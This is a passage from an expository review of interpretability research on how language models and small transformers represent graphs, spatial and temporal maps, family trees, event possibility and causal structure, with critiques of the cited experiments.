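The evidence that trained networks assemble patterns step by step comes from plots of their vectors. Dai and colleagues took the vector at the last token of each graph, projected it onto a plane, and coloured each point by the correct answer. In layer 2, graphs with the answer 2431 lay near those with the answers 0431 and 2413. By layer 3, the 2431 graphs had moved closer to the 0431 graphs, whose answer shares three nodes with theirs, and in the last layer the groups were clearly separate. This fits the filtration account and shows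 that the network has found the answer before it starts to output it. But graphs with similar answers might cluster however the network finds those answers. A stronger test would patch a partial match from one run into another and check whether the later layers complete the wrong square.

### The width that exact matching would need

The construction in the proof keeps a separate score for every way of placing the pattern's nodes in the graph. For a pattern with k nodes and a graph with n nodes, the network's vectors therefore need a width of order nᵏ. For the largest graphs in the study, with 16 nodes, this gives:

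- 16³ = 4,096 scores for a triangle
- 16⁴ = 65,536 for a square
- 16⁵ = 1,048,576 for a pentagon

The trained networks had vectors of only 384 numbers, too few to keep a separate number for every candidate, even for triangles. Whatever they learned is therefore more compact than the construction in the proof. It is also less reliable, since the construction is guaranteed to give the correct answer and the best network missed one pentagon in nine.

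A language model probably can't match large patterns exactly in a single pass by this method, because matching a five-node pattern in a context with 1,000 things would need 10¹⁵ scores. The theorem shows only that a width of order nᵏ is enough, so a more efficient method might need less. But subgraph matching is NP-complete, so a compact method that works for every pattern and every graph probably doesn't exist. If models recognise concepts by matching, they must rely on small patterns, on labels that rule out most candidates early, or on approximations that sometimes fail.

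A network can also write down intermediate results. For example, the shape that Dai and colleagues call a house is a triangle on top of a square. A network that first outputs the triangles and squares it has found, then combines them, doesn't have to search for all five nodes at once, so the largest term falls from n⁵ to n⁴ as long as each part occurs only a few times. Training a three-layer network to do this raised its accuracy on a square with a diagonal from 20% to 66%. On the most complex shape, a four-layer network improved only from 12% to 23%.

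Labels also helped the networks find real-world patterns. Some concepts in chemistry are labelled subgraphs, such as a carboxyl group, which is a carbon atom with a particular arrangement of oxygen and hydrogen around it. When Dai and colleagues added atom types to the graph descriptions, their networks located carboxyl groups in 92% of test molecules and benzene rings in 72%.

### Matching the pattern or recognising the request

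A network that could find any pattern described to it would be comparing two graphs. To test whether their networks did this, Dai and colleagues damaged the descriptions. One network had learned to find both triangles and squares, and accepted "A:BC,B:C" as a description of a triangle, meaning that A points to B and C, and B points to C. It found 98% of triangles when given the full description and 92% when given only the punctuation.

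Another network had learned to find plain squares and squares with a diagonal. Given only the letter "C", it found 91% of the plain squares, and given only "A", it found 86% of those with a diagonal. A single letter doesn't describe a graph, so the network must have learned a separate way to find each shape and used the letter to choose between them. Dai and colleagues conclude that such networks reduce a described pattern to a few key tokens without fully representing its structure.

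This is less of a problem for the matching hypothesis than it may seem, because people also recognise a side effect without first hearing a definition, and a stored detector triggered by a word is a plausible way to hold a concept. But it still means that these networks' ability to find squares gives little reason to expect them to find a new pattern from its description.

Dai and colleagues tested a pretrained model by fine-tuning the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find triangles. Its vectors also clustered by answer. For example, vectors for the answers 302 and 304 were easier to separate at layer 23 than at layer 17. Two standard measures of how well the clusters matched the answers rose with depth, then fell slightly in the last layers. This shows that a pretrained model can learn to organise its vectors in a similar way. But because the fine-tuning taught the model the task,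 the result is not evidence that it already used such a process when reading ordinary text.

### Graphs taught in a prompt

Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by teaching a model a new graph in the prompt. Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", on a 4 × 4 grid and listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. They gave Llama-3.1-8B this list to continue and scored it by the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

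As the list grew longer, the model's average vectors for the words formed a pattern like the grid. The pattern was visible in the first two principal components, the two directions along which the vectors varied most. In another test the graph was a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The vectors for the two words were still close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but were nearly opposite each other by layer 26.

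The new structure didn't always displace the old one. Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Even so, the model predicted the scrambled neighbours well when given enough context.

On the grid, Dirichlet energy, which is lower when the vectors of neighbours lie closer together, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the graph and then uses it to predict. They also considered whether the model merely copied neighbours it had already read. If it did so perfectly, its expected accuracy after l words on a graph with n nodes would be

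1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

which treats each word in the walk as an independent random draw. For a grid of 25 words, this gives 87% after 50 words. The model's accuracy followed a different curve, with a slow phase and then a fast one, so Park and colleagues reject copying as an explanation.

However, the curve rules out only perfect copying. A model might need to read a pair of words several times before copying it with confidence. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the task with models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, interprets its reference lines for copying more cautiously. The lines mark where copying a word's earlier successor becomes possible, not an upper limit on what a model can learn about the graph.

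### Can induction heads explain the map?

In March 2026, Andy Arditi proposed a simpler explanation. The walk moves only between neighbours, so any word that has already followed "apple" can follow it again. An induction head could therefore solve the task one edge at a time, without representing the whole grid.

To test this, Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, first identified the relevant heads in Llama-3.1-8B by giving it random tokens that repeated after 32 positions. He then switched off the heads that behaved most like induction heads or previous-token heads and measured accuracy on the grid task:

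| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid in the vectors but made the model predict badly, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear as well.

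Arditi argues that previous-token heads create the map as a by-product. Such a head adds information about the previous word to the current word's vector, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the vector for each word becomes a mixture of the word itself and its neighbours:

new vector = old vector + average of the neighbours' old vectors

A chain of three words shows why this produces a map. Suppose Rain, Wet and Slippery start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, so every pair is 1.41 apart and the distances don't reflect the chain. After one round of mixing, Wet is 0.71 from both Rain and Slippery, which are still 1.41 apart, so the three points lie on a straight line with Wet in the middle. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and after one round their first two principal components showed a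 clear 4 × 4 grid.

This is a reason for caution when interpreting such maps, because a simple averaging step can produce an almost perfect layout even if nothing uses it. But Arditi acknowledges that the real network is more complicated, since its heads transform the information they copy and many layers process it further. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the list, so if mixing alone produced the map, it would probably appear earlier than it does.

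*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the map affects the model's predictions. Deleting the three directions that contained most of the map from the model's vectors reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the map as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing among the 16 words. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how those heads help the model predict.

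The result is evidence that the map is more than a by-product, but it doesn't show that the model uses a word's position on the map to predict its neighbours. The three directions also help to distinguish the words, so deleting them could make it harder for an induction head to look up the right one. One way to separate the two possibilities would be to move a word to a new place on the map and check whether the model predicts the neighbours of that place.

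### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for cases where copying edges and inferring a graph would give different results. They mixed stretches of two random walks, one on a grid and one on a ring, and in one version both graphs used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half of the text, some principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors showed the grid and others showed the ring. They describe these as orthogonal subspaces, meaning that the directions in one are at right angles to those in the other, and argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blended map.

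Principal components are always at right angles to each other, so the right angles alone are not evidence. The more relevant result is that the two graphs appeared in different components, but a blend of the graphs might also produce this. If each word's vector contains an average of its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, some directions could mainly reflect one graph and some the other. Applying Arditi's mixing step to random vectors with both graphs at once would test whether this happens.

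They also report that the map improved along with the predictions, but their own measure doesn't support this. For the ring, their version of Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the fit improves, rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. The rise is smaller than the reported spread of 0.076, so it is only weak evidence that the fit got worse.

Their interventions provide more direct evidence. They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with one walk on the grid and one on the ring, both ending on the same word. They took the model's vector at the last word of the grid prompt and patched it into the run on the ring prompt. They measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch. The shift was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

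A nearly complete switch at layer 30 is unsurprising, since the model has only 32 layers and its prediction is almost finished by then. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore looked separately at grid edges that never occurred in the ring prompt. Patching in layers 26 and 30 made the model favour these unseen neighbours too, which the researchers take as evidence against a mechanism that only replays edges from the prompt.

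But these edges were unseen only in the prompt that received the patch. The vector came from a walk on the grid, and a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the 24 edges about 58 times on average. An induction head could have found the neighbours in that walk and written them into the vector before the researchers copied it. A cleaner test would leave an edge out of both prompts and check whether the model could infer it from the rest of the graph.

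In the last experiment, they steered the model by adding a direction averaged over many contexts instead of copying a whole vector. To get this direction, they averaged the model's vectors over 1,000 grid contexts and over 1,000 ring contexts, and took the difference. Adding five times this difference to the vector at the end of new ring prompts moved the model's preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 0.019, and a difference calculated from shuffled labels moved it by −0.006. Subtracting the original difference moved the preference away from the grid, to a score of −0.192 on the same scale.

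The study's best evidence for something more general than copying is that a single direction works across hundreds of prompts, so it can't be a record of the particular edges in one of them. The direction need not represent the grid's shape, though. Park and colleagues noted that a random walk visits the middle of a grid more often than its border, whereas it visits every part of a ring equally often. If the words kept their places from one prompt to the next, a direction that simply promoted the words in the middle would also favour grid neighbours, and neither control would detect this. The direction was also much less effective for individual edges that the prompt hadn't contained.

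Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies edges and represents the graph as a whole. The evidence for copying is stronger, because switching off a few dozen attention heads removes most of the model's ability. Whether the model also represents the whole graph matters mainly for tasks that copying can't solve.

### Using the graph for a new task

Lepori and colleagues gave models such a task. After a random walk on a grid, the prompt listed pairs of words that followed a hidden rule, such as "the second word is two steps below the first", and the model had to complete another pair. The two words in a pair never appear next to each other in the walk, so an induction head can't supply the answer.

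The open models they tested did poorly. Some reached about 40% with the two-step rule on the 4 × 4 grid, but this may overstate how well they understood the grid. Only eight pairs of words fit the rule, the prompt showed six of them, and no word appears in more than one pair. That leaves three unused words besides the one in the question, so a model that guessed among them would be right a third of the time.

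Some of the same models got more than 75% right when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The grid was less clear in the vectors for the words in the examples than in those for the same words in the walk, which suggests that the models had formed a map but did not carry it over to the new task.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included coordinates, the two Gemini models tested reached nearly perfect accuracy, so they could apply the rule once they had the graph. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

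There is good causal evidence that models match single labelled edges of graphs in a prompt, and weaker evidence that they also use a representation of the whole graph. The graphs in these experiments were undirected, and an edge meant only that two words could follow each other, so even a model that recovered the whole grid would learn nothing about causes from it.

### Concepts learned in training

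The matching hypothesis is mainly about concepts that a model brings to a text, such as "side effect", which it must have stored during training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* how a very small network can store relational patterns and recognise them in context. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and amounts to a directed graph with a probability on every arrow.

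When the set contained many chains, the networks learned an induction head, which estimates the probabilities afresh from each sequence. With few chains, they memorised them and learned to identify which one had produced the sequence. In these networks, the first layer encodes pairs of neighbouring states, and the second averages these codes over the whole sequence. The network uses the average to identify the chain, then predicts the next state from that chain's stored probabilities. Identifying a memorised chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating its probabilities afresh, much as a reader who already has a concept can recognise an instance from a few clues.

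This is an example of a network recognising a stored graph from its edges. But the states have the same names every time, so the network never has to work out which state plays which role, as it would to recognise a side effect in a story about a road. Dai and colleagues' networks could assign new nodes to roles, but their input was graphs already written out as lists of edges. Neither study combines storage, new names and ordinary language.

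Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from ordinary language in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They asked models to name everyday objects from descriptions, after showing them examples of the task. Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly the right word 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24.

From about the middle layers onwards, the concept vectors kept nearly the same arrangement within a shared set of directions. Xu and colleagues call this conceptual subspace "approximately isomorphic" across layers, meaning that the similarities between concepts stay almost the same, not that two graphs match. They then replaced the descriptions in the examples with wrong ones, which made the correct answer less probable. Patching only the subspace part of the original vector back in at around layer 40 recovered 91% of the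 lost log-probability, far more than patching a random subspace of the same size.

The subspace therefore contains information that the model uses to name a concept from its description. The study doesn't show that the model finds the name by matching relations. A description such as "a device that punches holes in paper" contains words that strongly suggest the answer, and a model could add up those associations without working out how the device, the holes and the paper are related. The arrangement of the subspace shows how similar concepts are to each other, but the matching hypothesis is about the relations within each concept.

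A direct test of the hypothesis would need to keep the words and change the causal relations. In "The drug lowered her blood pressure and gave her a cough", the drug is a common cause of both effects, and the cough is a side effect. In "The drug gave her a cough, and the cough lowered her blood pressure", the events form a chain, and the cough is the means by which the drug works. If a model recognises side effects by their pattern, researchers should be able to find the internal vectors that represent the link from the cough to the blood pressure in the second sentence. Patching those vectors into the first sentence should stop the model from classifying the cough as a side effect. The same patch should also work in the example of the road and the field, where all the nouns are different.

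## World structure found inside pretrained language models

Widely used language models learn from ordinary text. To study them, researchers pick a part of the world they already understand, such as geography or the calendar, and look for the same arrangement in the model's vectors. Any match is with the real world rather than an invented one. But researchers can't change the world, have people write about it again and retrain the model, so it is often unclear how the match arose.

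### Colours, places and dates

Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with a colour space based on human perception, and found that the two partly agreed. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from language models' vectors. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered chronological and spatial order from output embeddings alone, so such information isn't confined to a model's inner layers.

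Much simpler methods had already produced maps from text. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities in 2009 from which words occur together. Later researchers predicted the coordinates, population and GDP of cities and countries from word2vec, a model that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three early transformers were no better than word2vec at predicting where cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this comparison covered only small models and a few hundred cities, but they didn't test fixed word vectors on their own data.

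### How word counts can produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why simple methods work. Models like word2vec learn only from how often each pair of words occurs close together. For each pair, we can calculate a score:

score = (observed − expected) ÷ (average of observed and expected)

"Observed" means how often the two words occur near each other, and "expected" means how often they would by chance. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training makes the dot product of the two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) roughly equal to this score.

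Suppose the name of each season occurs near itself three times as often as expected, near a neighbouring season exactly as often as expected, and near the opposite season a third as often as expected. The scores are then 1, 0 and −1. The four vectors must therefore have length 1, with neighbouring seasons at right angles and opposite seasons pointing in opposite directions. One solution is (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter, and every other solution has the same shape. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, even though the model learned only from counts of word pairs.

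The example works because each score depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes the counts for months and historical years well. They prove that under this symmetry the vectors consist of waves that rise and fall smoothly along the calendar or timeline. The slowest waves are the largest, and they put the months on a circle and the years on an open curve. Faster waves add ripples. A linear probe can approximate a date or a latitude by adding up a few slow waves, and including faster ones improves the estimate.

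The same reasoning applies to maps. Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two US states' names appear together depends only on the distance between the states. The patterns they predicted from this assumption resembled those in word embeddings and a large language model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

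When Karkada and colleagues removed all the counts for pairs of months from Wikipedia's word statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but words for numbers were not. Similarly, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen from word counts, and explains why they remain when the word pairs involved are removed.

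### Does this explain the match or explain it away?

On this account, the circle in the vectors comes from the actual yearly cycle by way of word counts. The time of year affects both whether people write "ski" and whether they write "December", so the two words occur together. On a planet without seasons, "ski" would be no more common near "December" than near "June".

The account does undermine the inference that a model with a map in its vectors must have learned more than surface statistics, because a map of this kind is a summary of those statistics. "World Properties without World Models" therefore proposes rerunning published analyses with fixed word vectors in place of a language model's activations, as a control. If a probe predicts latitude equally well from both, its success is little evidence that the language model has learned more than word associations.

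Whether a model uses a map is a separate question from where the map came from. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use circular representations to answer questions like which month comes five months after November. Chen and colleagues found that moving a city's vector made a model worse at naming the city's country, which also suggests that models use their maps. A structure that comes from word counts can therefore meet the definition of a world model.

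It still wouldn't be a causal model, because the score for a pair of words is the same in either order and so doesn't indicate the direction of causation.

### A family tree in the vectors

*Investigating Representation Universality*, by Baek, Li and Tegmark, studies how language models represent descent, which has a direction because if Ada is Ben's ancestor, Ben isn't Ada's. The researchers gave models a fictional family history in the prompt and asked who was related to whom, so this structure came from the prompt, not from training. They used what they call a cone probe to look for a tree-like subspace in the residual stream.

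In a cone embedding, each person is a point, and their descendants are exactly the people whose points lie inside a cone that starts there. For example, suppose the cones open downwards and widen by one unit on each side for every unit of depth. A grandmother could be at (0, 0), with her two daughters at (−2, −2) and (2, −2) and a grandchild at (−2, −3). The grandchild is inside the cones of the grandmother and the first daughter but outside the second daughter's cone. Baek and colleagues first saw cone embeddings in a small network that learned the descendant relation on a tree of 15 people.

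To check that the tree wasn't just an artifact of the probe, Baek and colleagues also patched activations between runs and tested whether the subspace affected the answers. They report results for five language models. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, patching in activations from a different family tree changed the answers accordingly. In the abstract, Baek and colleagues write more cautiously that the evidence "might support" a universal way of representing graphs, and that the lack of a known correct representation makes the question hard to study.

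The result is closer to a causal graph than a circle of months is, because the relation has a direction and the patching tests whether the model uses it. But a cone represents ancestry without showing which ancestors are parents. This matters little in a family tree, where anyone who knows all the ancestors can work out the parents, but it can matter a great deal in a causal graph. For example, Rain → Wet → Slippery would give the same cones with or without an extra arrow from Rain to Slippery, but only with that arrow could rain make the pavement slippery even if somebody kept it dry.

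### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A person who knows how things work can also tell which events are possible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested whether language models represent this distinction, in the study that Brown University described. They used four categories, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink:

- Probable: with ice
- Improbable: with snow
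- Impossible: with fire
- Inconceivable: with yesterday

An impossible event breaks a law of nature. An inconceivable one doesn't make enough sense for the question of possibility to arise.

Lepori and colleagues studied 11 models from four families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in category but otherwise matched closely, and took its vector at the final full stop of each. For each pair of categories, they then calculated a "modal difference vector":

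difference vector = average of (vector for the first sentence − vector for the second)

To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's vector with the difference vector and put the sentence with the higher score in the first category. They chose the layer for each comparison by cross-validation, testing on sentences left out of the average.

This method could easily pick up something other than possibility, such as how common the words are. The researchers who wrote the sentences used to build the vectors report that the four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text, which reduces this risk. Lepori and colleagues also tested the vectors on three other datasets. One included biological impossibilities, such as a person being born with two wings, whereas the original impossible sentences broke physical laws. Another contained pairs of sentences with the same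 words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The third contained nonsense with closely related words, such as scientific research funded by a microscope, and improbable events with less closely related words, such as research funded by a traveller.

For models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors were at least as accurate as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much more accurate. They also beat random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. The advantage held on the pairs designed to mislead. Brown University reports about 85% accuracy even in distinguishing improbable from impossible events, where chance is 50%. Sentence probability is less reliable because it also depends on wording and topic, so a strange sentence about a possible event can be less probable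 than a fluent one about an impossible event.

Below about 2 billion parameters, the vectors worked less well on new datasets, and the models' sentence probabilities were more accurate than the vectors at telling probable sentences from inconceivable ones. Six of the 11 models are below this size, including all four versions of GPT-2, the oldest family. Differences in size therefore partly overlap with differences in age and training data, although the smallest Llama and OLMo models are also below the threshold. Smaller models could already separate inconceivable sentences from the rest, so not all the distinctions first appear at 2 billion parameters.

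### The order in which the distinctions appear

The distinctions emerged in the same order as models got larger, as training progressed and from earlier to later layers:

1. Inconceivable against everything else
2. Probable against impossible
3. Probable against improbable
4. Improbable against impossible

Lepori and colleagues tracked one model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, through training. It learned coarse distinctions before fine ones, and they note that young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible ones. Word statistics may be enough for the first distinction, because "yesterday" hardly ever follows "chilled the drink with". The distinction between improbable and impossible events is harder to explain this way, since writers rarely mention either as something that happened.

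### Agreement with human doubts

People don't always agree on what is possible. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors reflect these disagreements. They gave each sentence three coordinates, its scores on the vectors for probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict how people's answers would divide, leaving out each scenario in turn and predicting it from the others. These examples use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

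| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions based on difference vectors change with people's answers, while those based on sentence probability barely change. Across three datasets, the difference vectors also gave better overall predictions than the alternatives and were better at identifying which sentences people disagreed about. The regression learned from people's answers how to turn the three scores into percentages, so the percentages aren't the language model's own estimates, though Brown University's account may suggest they are.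 The language model contributed an arrangement of sentences that made this conversion possible.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the three vectors with people's ratings of sentences. The probable–improbable vector mainly tracked how likely people thought an event was, and the impossible–inconceivable vector tracked how easy a sentence was to imagine. The improbable–impossible vector, the most relevant to causes, correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of imagining and grammaticality. It therefore isn't clear what these models rely on when they distinguish an odd event from one that breaks a law of nature.

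Most of this evidence comes from decoding, and a model might not use the information that can be decoded from it. Lepori and colleagues address this by adding the vectors to a model's activations as it writes, and report preliminary evidence that this can steer the text. Their test is much less thorough than the Othello experiments, which checked whether each edit produced the correct new set of legal moves.

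### Knowing what causes permit

Lepori told Brown University that the work offers some evidence that models encode "something like the causal constraints of the real world". A causal constraint rules out some events, while a causal graph also shows how possible events depend on each other.

Different causal graphs can permit the same events. Suppose that on one street, rain makes the pavement slippery only by wetting it (Rain → Wet → Slippery). On another, rain wets the pavement and separately brings out oil that makes it slippery (Wet ← Rain → Slippery). On both streets, "The rain made the pavement slippery" describes a possible event and "The rain dried the pavement" an impossible one. A model could classify both sentences correctly using only a list of what rain can and can't do.

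The streets differ once somebody intervenes. We'd expect "She dried the pavement, and it stayed just as slippery" in the second street but not in the first. To test whether a model knows this, researchers could describe one street or the other to it and use difference vectors to help measure where it places that sentence. A model that held only a list of constraints would place it in the same position for both streets. Lepori and colleagues suggest a related experiment, using the vectors to check which violations of physics a model treats as impossible.

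### Do different models arrive at the same structure?

If the world shapes models' vectors, models trained separately might develop similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality.

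Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model's vectors are used to find the ten most similar other pictures, and a language model's vectors are used to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions. More capable language models tended to score higher.

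*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated vectors. One reason is that wider vectors have more numbers that can line up by chance. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, repeated the entire comparison many times, and measured how far the real score exceeded the scores from shuffled captions.

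After the correction, little evidence remained that the overall arrangements converge. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which things are close neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

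Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this overstates the agreement. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours may be whatever other vehicles are in the set. With 15 million pictures, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. The score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models continued to agree on 35% to 62% of neighbours as the collection grew.

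Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved the match between the models only up to a point, so missing information in the captions doesn't fully explain the difference. They also found that, for recent language models, the match levelled off as capability increased when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

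*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies to Gröger and colleagues by comparing graphs. The researchers build a graph for each model by linking the closest items first, then adding the next shortest links that join separate groups, until everything is connected. Each graph of n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two graphs have in common. If two models both link Paris with Lyon, London with Leeds, and Paris with London, they have the same graph even if one puts the French and English cities ten times as far apart as the other does. By this measure, after correcting for chance, agreement generally grew with capability for the overall structure as well as for close neighbours. It weakened when the researchers also required the distances to match.

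Both graphs have the same named items, so this is a strict test of whether their edges match. However, an edge here means only that two items have similar vectors.

### Agreement among language models

Language models resemble each other more closely than they resemble vision models. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At matching depths, most model pairs they show scored above 0.7 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

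Hu and colleagues also studied how context changes a concept. They compared a word's vector after a neutral prompt, such as "Thinking of the following concept: hammer", with its vector after a prompt that drew attention to something specific, such as the feelings the word evokes. The difference is the word's displacement. If "hammer" shifts much as "saw" and "nail" do in one model, its displacement in another should be close to a weighted average of the displacements of "saw" and "nail" there. To test this, they used the weights from one model to predict the displacements of unseen words in three others. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights or random vectors.

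The displacements in more capable models were also more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the study. One measure correlated at 0.78 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but only at 0.31 with model size, which was not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may simply have better training data.

They argue that the shared structure isn't just a product of surface statistics, because the language models agreed with each other much more than with the fixed word vectors from word2vec and GloVe, and because scrambling the contexts sharply reduced the agreement. These controls rule out an explanation based only on which pairs of words occur together. But all the models could also have learned longer patterns from the text, such as how people typically continue a sentence about the feelings that hammers evoke.

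Baek and colleagues tested similarity more directly by joining the early layers of one language model to the late layers of another. If the two models represent things in compatible ways, the combined model should still predict text well. According to IAIFI's summary, some pairs worked with little loss in performance, and models with related architectures worked better together. A small trained linear map connected the layers, so its training may explain some of the success.

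### Shared text or shared world

Language models train on much of the same text, so when they give the same answers, the reason may be that shared text rather than an understanding of the world. In the study by Hu and colleagues, all six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, and Mistral's developers derived three of the other models from a larger one. Models from different companies also learn from large collections of web text, which are likely to overlap.

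*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared how small language models arrange different categories of statement. Agreement between models averaged 0.861 within families and 0.786 across them. Most of the arrangement was therefore shared, but models in the same family agreed more, which suggests that a model's origins matter. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training text from that of architecture, since models in a family often share both.

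Models' representations can agree partly because the models were tested on the same materials. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted vectors for more than 1,000 concepts from contrasting stories and found that the relations among concepts were largely the same in three models. The paper interprets this shared arrangement as reflecting the contrasts between the stories. If every model is given the same story about jealousy, some of the similarity among their vectors for jealousy comes from the story.

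Comparisons with vision models avoid some of these problems, because a vision model can learn from pictures without reading any captions. But people choose which pictures to take and post online, and Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce the broad agreement they found. A stronger test would compare models trained on separate texts about the same part of the world, and then models trained on texts that give a consistently false account of it. If the second group agreed on the false account, agreement between models would be poor evidence that they reflect the world rather than their texts.

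Even if models agree because of how the world is, their agreement might not reflect its causal structure. Any number of models trained only on observations of the two coins could agree perfectly, but their agreement would not show whether Y copies X or both copy a hidden coin.

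## How language models answer questions about cause and structure

The most direct way to find out what a language model has learned about causes is to ask it. This works even for commercial models whose internal vectors outsiders can't read, but the answers can be hard to interpret.

A model that correctly says rain makes pavements wet may only be repeating what thousands of documents mention. Wrong answers may also come from the format of the test. A model that must reply at once with a single word cannot write down intermediate steps, and many people would also fail a long sum under that rule. Some questions are ambiguous, and some have a wrong answer key.

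### Which of two things is the cause?

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables and asked which one causes the other. A typical question would be whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. Some of the pairs came from the Tübingen collection, which contains real measurements for 108 pairs of variables. Researchers use it to test algorithms that infer causes from the measurements, but the language models could answer from the names alone.

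Models did well on these pairs, but anyone who has read about mountains can answer the question about altitude without inferring anything from data. Zečević and colleagues therefore say that high accuracy on the collection doesn't imply that a model can infer causes. They add that the collection's compilers don't guarantee that every answer in it is correct.

A model may also have memorised the test. Kıcıman and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 parts of the dataset and asked it to fill in the rest. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), it recalled 58% of the remaining cells and 19% of entire rows. Newer models recall some benchmarks even better. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested how many variables models could name from benchmark causal graphs. Four of the five larger models named all seven variables in one graph,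 and the fifth named six. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters named nine of the 15 variables in another graph. A current model's high score on such a familiar benchmark would be hard to interpret.

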